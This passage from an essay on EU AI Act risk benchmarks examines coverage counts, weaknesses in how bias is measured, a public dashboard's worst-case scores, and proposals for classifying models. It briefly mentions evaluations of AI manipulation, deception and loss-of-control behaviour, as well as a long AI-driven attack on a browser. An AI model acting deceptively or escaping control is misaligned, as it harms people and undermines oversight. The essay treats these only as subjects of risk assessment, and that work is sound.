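That check barely tests the model's labels for the rare categories. If only 17 of 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a proportional sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them, so the experts probably saw none. If the model wrongly labelled one question in 1,000, it would make about 195 mistakes, far more than the counts for CBRN and cyber combined. The small counts and the zeros are therefore rough. The contrast with bias would still hold, because even if the true number of CBRN questions were ten times higher, it would be under 200.

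The large numbers have problems too. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, because the study counts any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But not knowing a country's capital isn't quite the same fault as inventing a court case.

Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the benchmarks cover each of the four specified risks. They report 88.2% for harmful manipulation and less than 2% for each of the others. The first figure is high because they count hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

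The study left out much of what developers do, including confidential tests. Its survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, but the study's six benchmarks didn't include them. Counting questions also undervalues long tasks. The test in which GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours attacking a browser would count as one item, although it revealed more than hundreds of exam questions could.

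### A narrower version of the argument

A category can have many test questions and still be poorly tested. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering supplies 96.4% of the bias questions, and recent Claude models answer every question in half of it correctly. A developer could reasonably argue that this benchmark can't support a threshold because it doesn't measure how many people a biased model would harm.

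A virology quiz doesn't show how many people would die in an attack, but OpenAI still uses experts' scores as a reference point. Discrimination tests could have reference points too. US employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which they look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule is crude and isn't EU law, but a developer could use it until somebody finds a better one.

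The measurement itself would be fairly cheap. Suppose a tester gives a model 10,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and makes it choose one from each pair. An unbiased model should choose each group about 50% of the time, with a standard error of

0.5 / √10,000 = 0.5 percentage points

A result of 51% would be two standard errors from 50%, so the test could detect quite a small preference. It is harder to decide how large a preference should delay a release, but developers already make such judgements about acceptable harm for weapons.

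Developers also have weak data on frontier risks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates of these risks are mostly qualitative. It describes threats from autonomous behaviour as entirely novel, with no established way to assess them, yet still includes them among the risks a framework should cover. If loss of control can be included despite this, difficulty of measurement isn't a sound reason to exclude discrimination.

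The argument is much stronger for the broadest open categories, because nobody has proposed a reference point for concentration of power or for harm to "society as a whole", and a number chosen today would mean very little.

### What outsiders measure

The Code's list also affects independent testers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents a public website that grades 18 models using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. The site covers only the Code's four specified risks, so it grades models on cyber offence but not on discrimination or privacy.

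The researchers rewrite each item in several ways, for example by changing the wording or placing the request inside a realistic work task. They report the average score and a worst-case score, which uses each item's lowest result. The worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower, so a company that published only averages would hide a lot of bad answers. Claude Sonnet 5 falls from about 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, falls from about 72 to 36.

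Of the four risks, manipulation was the hardest to rewrite items for. A human reviewer judged that 96% of the sampled rewrites of loss-of-control items kept the original harm, compared with 67% for manipulation. These figures are rough because the sample had only 24 pairs for each risk, but they are another sign that a risk can be hard to measure even when assessing it is compulsory.

Emmerson and colleagues also let users decide how much a model's general ability should count. The site combines a safety score *s* with an ability score *c*, both out of 100, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

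score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

In an invented example, two models both have a safety score of 80. With *w* at 0.5, the stronger model, with an ability score of 60, gets √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the weaker model, with an ability score of 20, gets √(80 × 80), or 80. The same behaviour therefore counts as more dangerous in the stronger model. This formula is one way to express the Act's concern with advanced capabilities, and it would work just as well with a bias score.

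Emmerson and colleagues don't claim that their site measures legal compliance. They accept that experts could disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk. Only 10 of 21 surveyed users felt they understood what the scores don't represent.

### Two ways to trigger stricter rules

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, addresses an earlier question: how the EU should decide which models pose systemic risk. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren argues that capability is an incomplete guide, because a very capable model may be fairly safe and a less capable one may have dangerous tendencies.

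The proposal would therefore give all general-purpose models cheap tests of their abilities, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to more expensive tests for particular harms if they either scored above a set level or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. Regulators would use both sets of results to classify a model.

A trigger based on harmful tendencies could cover a model well behind the frontier. That is hard to reconcile with a legal definition that ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, although the Act lets the Commission designate models with an equivalent impact. Vanschoren mentions bias among the things safety benchmarks can reveal, so a bad bias score could in principle count towards classification.

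Vanschoren also observes that the Code puts more emphasis on security and misuse, and less on matters such as bias, than most traditional AI safety research does. This fits Prandi and colleagues' finding that researchers had written tens of thousands of bias questions before the Code made assessing other risks compulsory. The study recommends public funding for new benchmarks, especially for the four specified risks. That makes sense where tests are scarce, but realistic tests of hiring discrimination are also scarce, and they would not require a secure laboratory or classified information.
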